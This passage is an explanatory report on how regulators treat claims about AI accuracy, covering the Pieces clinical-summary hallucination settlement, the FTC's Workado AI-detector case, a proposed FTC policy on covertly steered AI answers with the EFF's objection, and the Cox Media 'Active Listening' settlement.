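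By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries with no severe hallucinations. Pieces took random summaries, had an AI system flag those that might contain a severe hallucination, and sent the flagged ones to a physician. If the AI system misses half of the severe hallucinations, the measured rate is half the true rate, and a larger sample won't correct that. To estimate how many it misses, physicians would also have to review some summaries that it didn't flag.

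The settlement imposed no fine and set no maximum error rate. If Pieces advertises error rates, it must disclose how it defines and calculates them. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. Pieces said that the industry has no common standard for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries. Without one, two vendors could advertise the same rate and mean different things by "severe".

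The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, brought a similar case against Workado in April 2025. Workado sold a detector meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that independent testing found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, and that Workado had developed the underlying model to classify only academic writing. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) adds that, according to the complaint, the model was trained on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT.

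The same detector could score 98% on academic abstracts and 53% on blog posts, so the dispute was largely about which texts the claim covered. The FTC's final order, approved in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them, and requires the company to keep that evidence. The order does not depend on whether a perfect detector is possible. Workado may advertise an imperfect one if its evidence supports the accuracy it claims.

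On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly steer their AI systems' answers towards ideological aims. The law firm FKKS's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the proposal treats AI companies' marketing as a promise of the best answer the technology allows. Steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users could then be deceptive. Ordinary mistakes would not automatically break the law, according to Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026).

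The FTC's AI policy proposal would give a government agency a say in which answers count as accurate. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object to this in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and they want the FTC to withdraw the proposal and focus on protecting consumers.

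The FTC has also continued to pursue companies over what their products can do. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 to settle allegations that they deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026). That case concerned whether the service worked as claimed, which is easier to establish than whether a grader's error rate is 1% or 5%.
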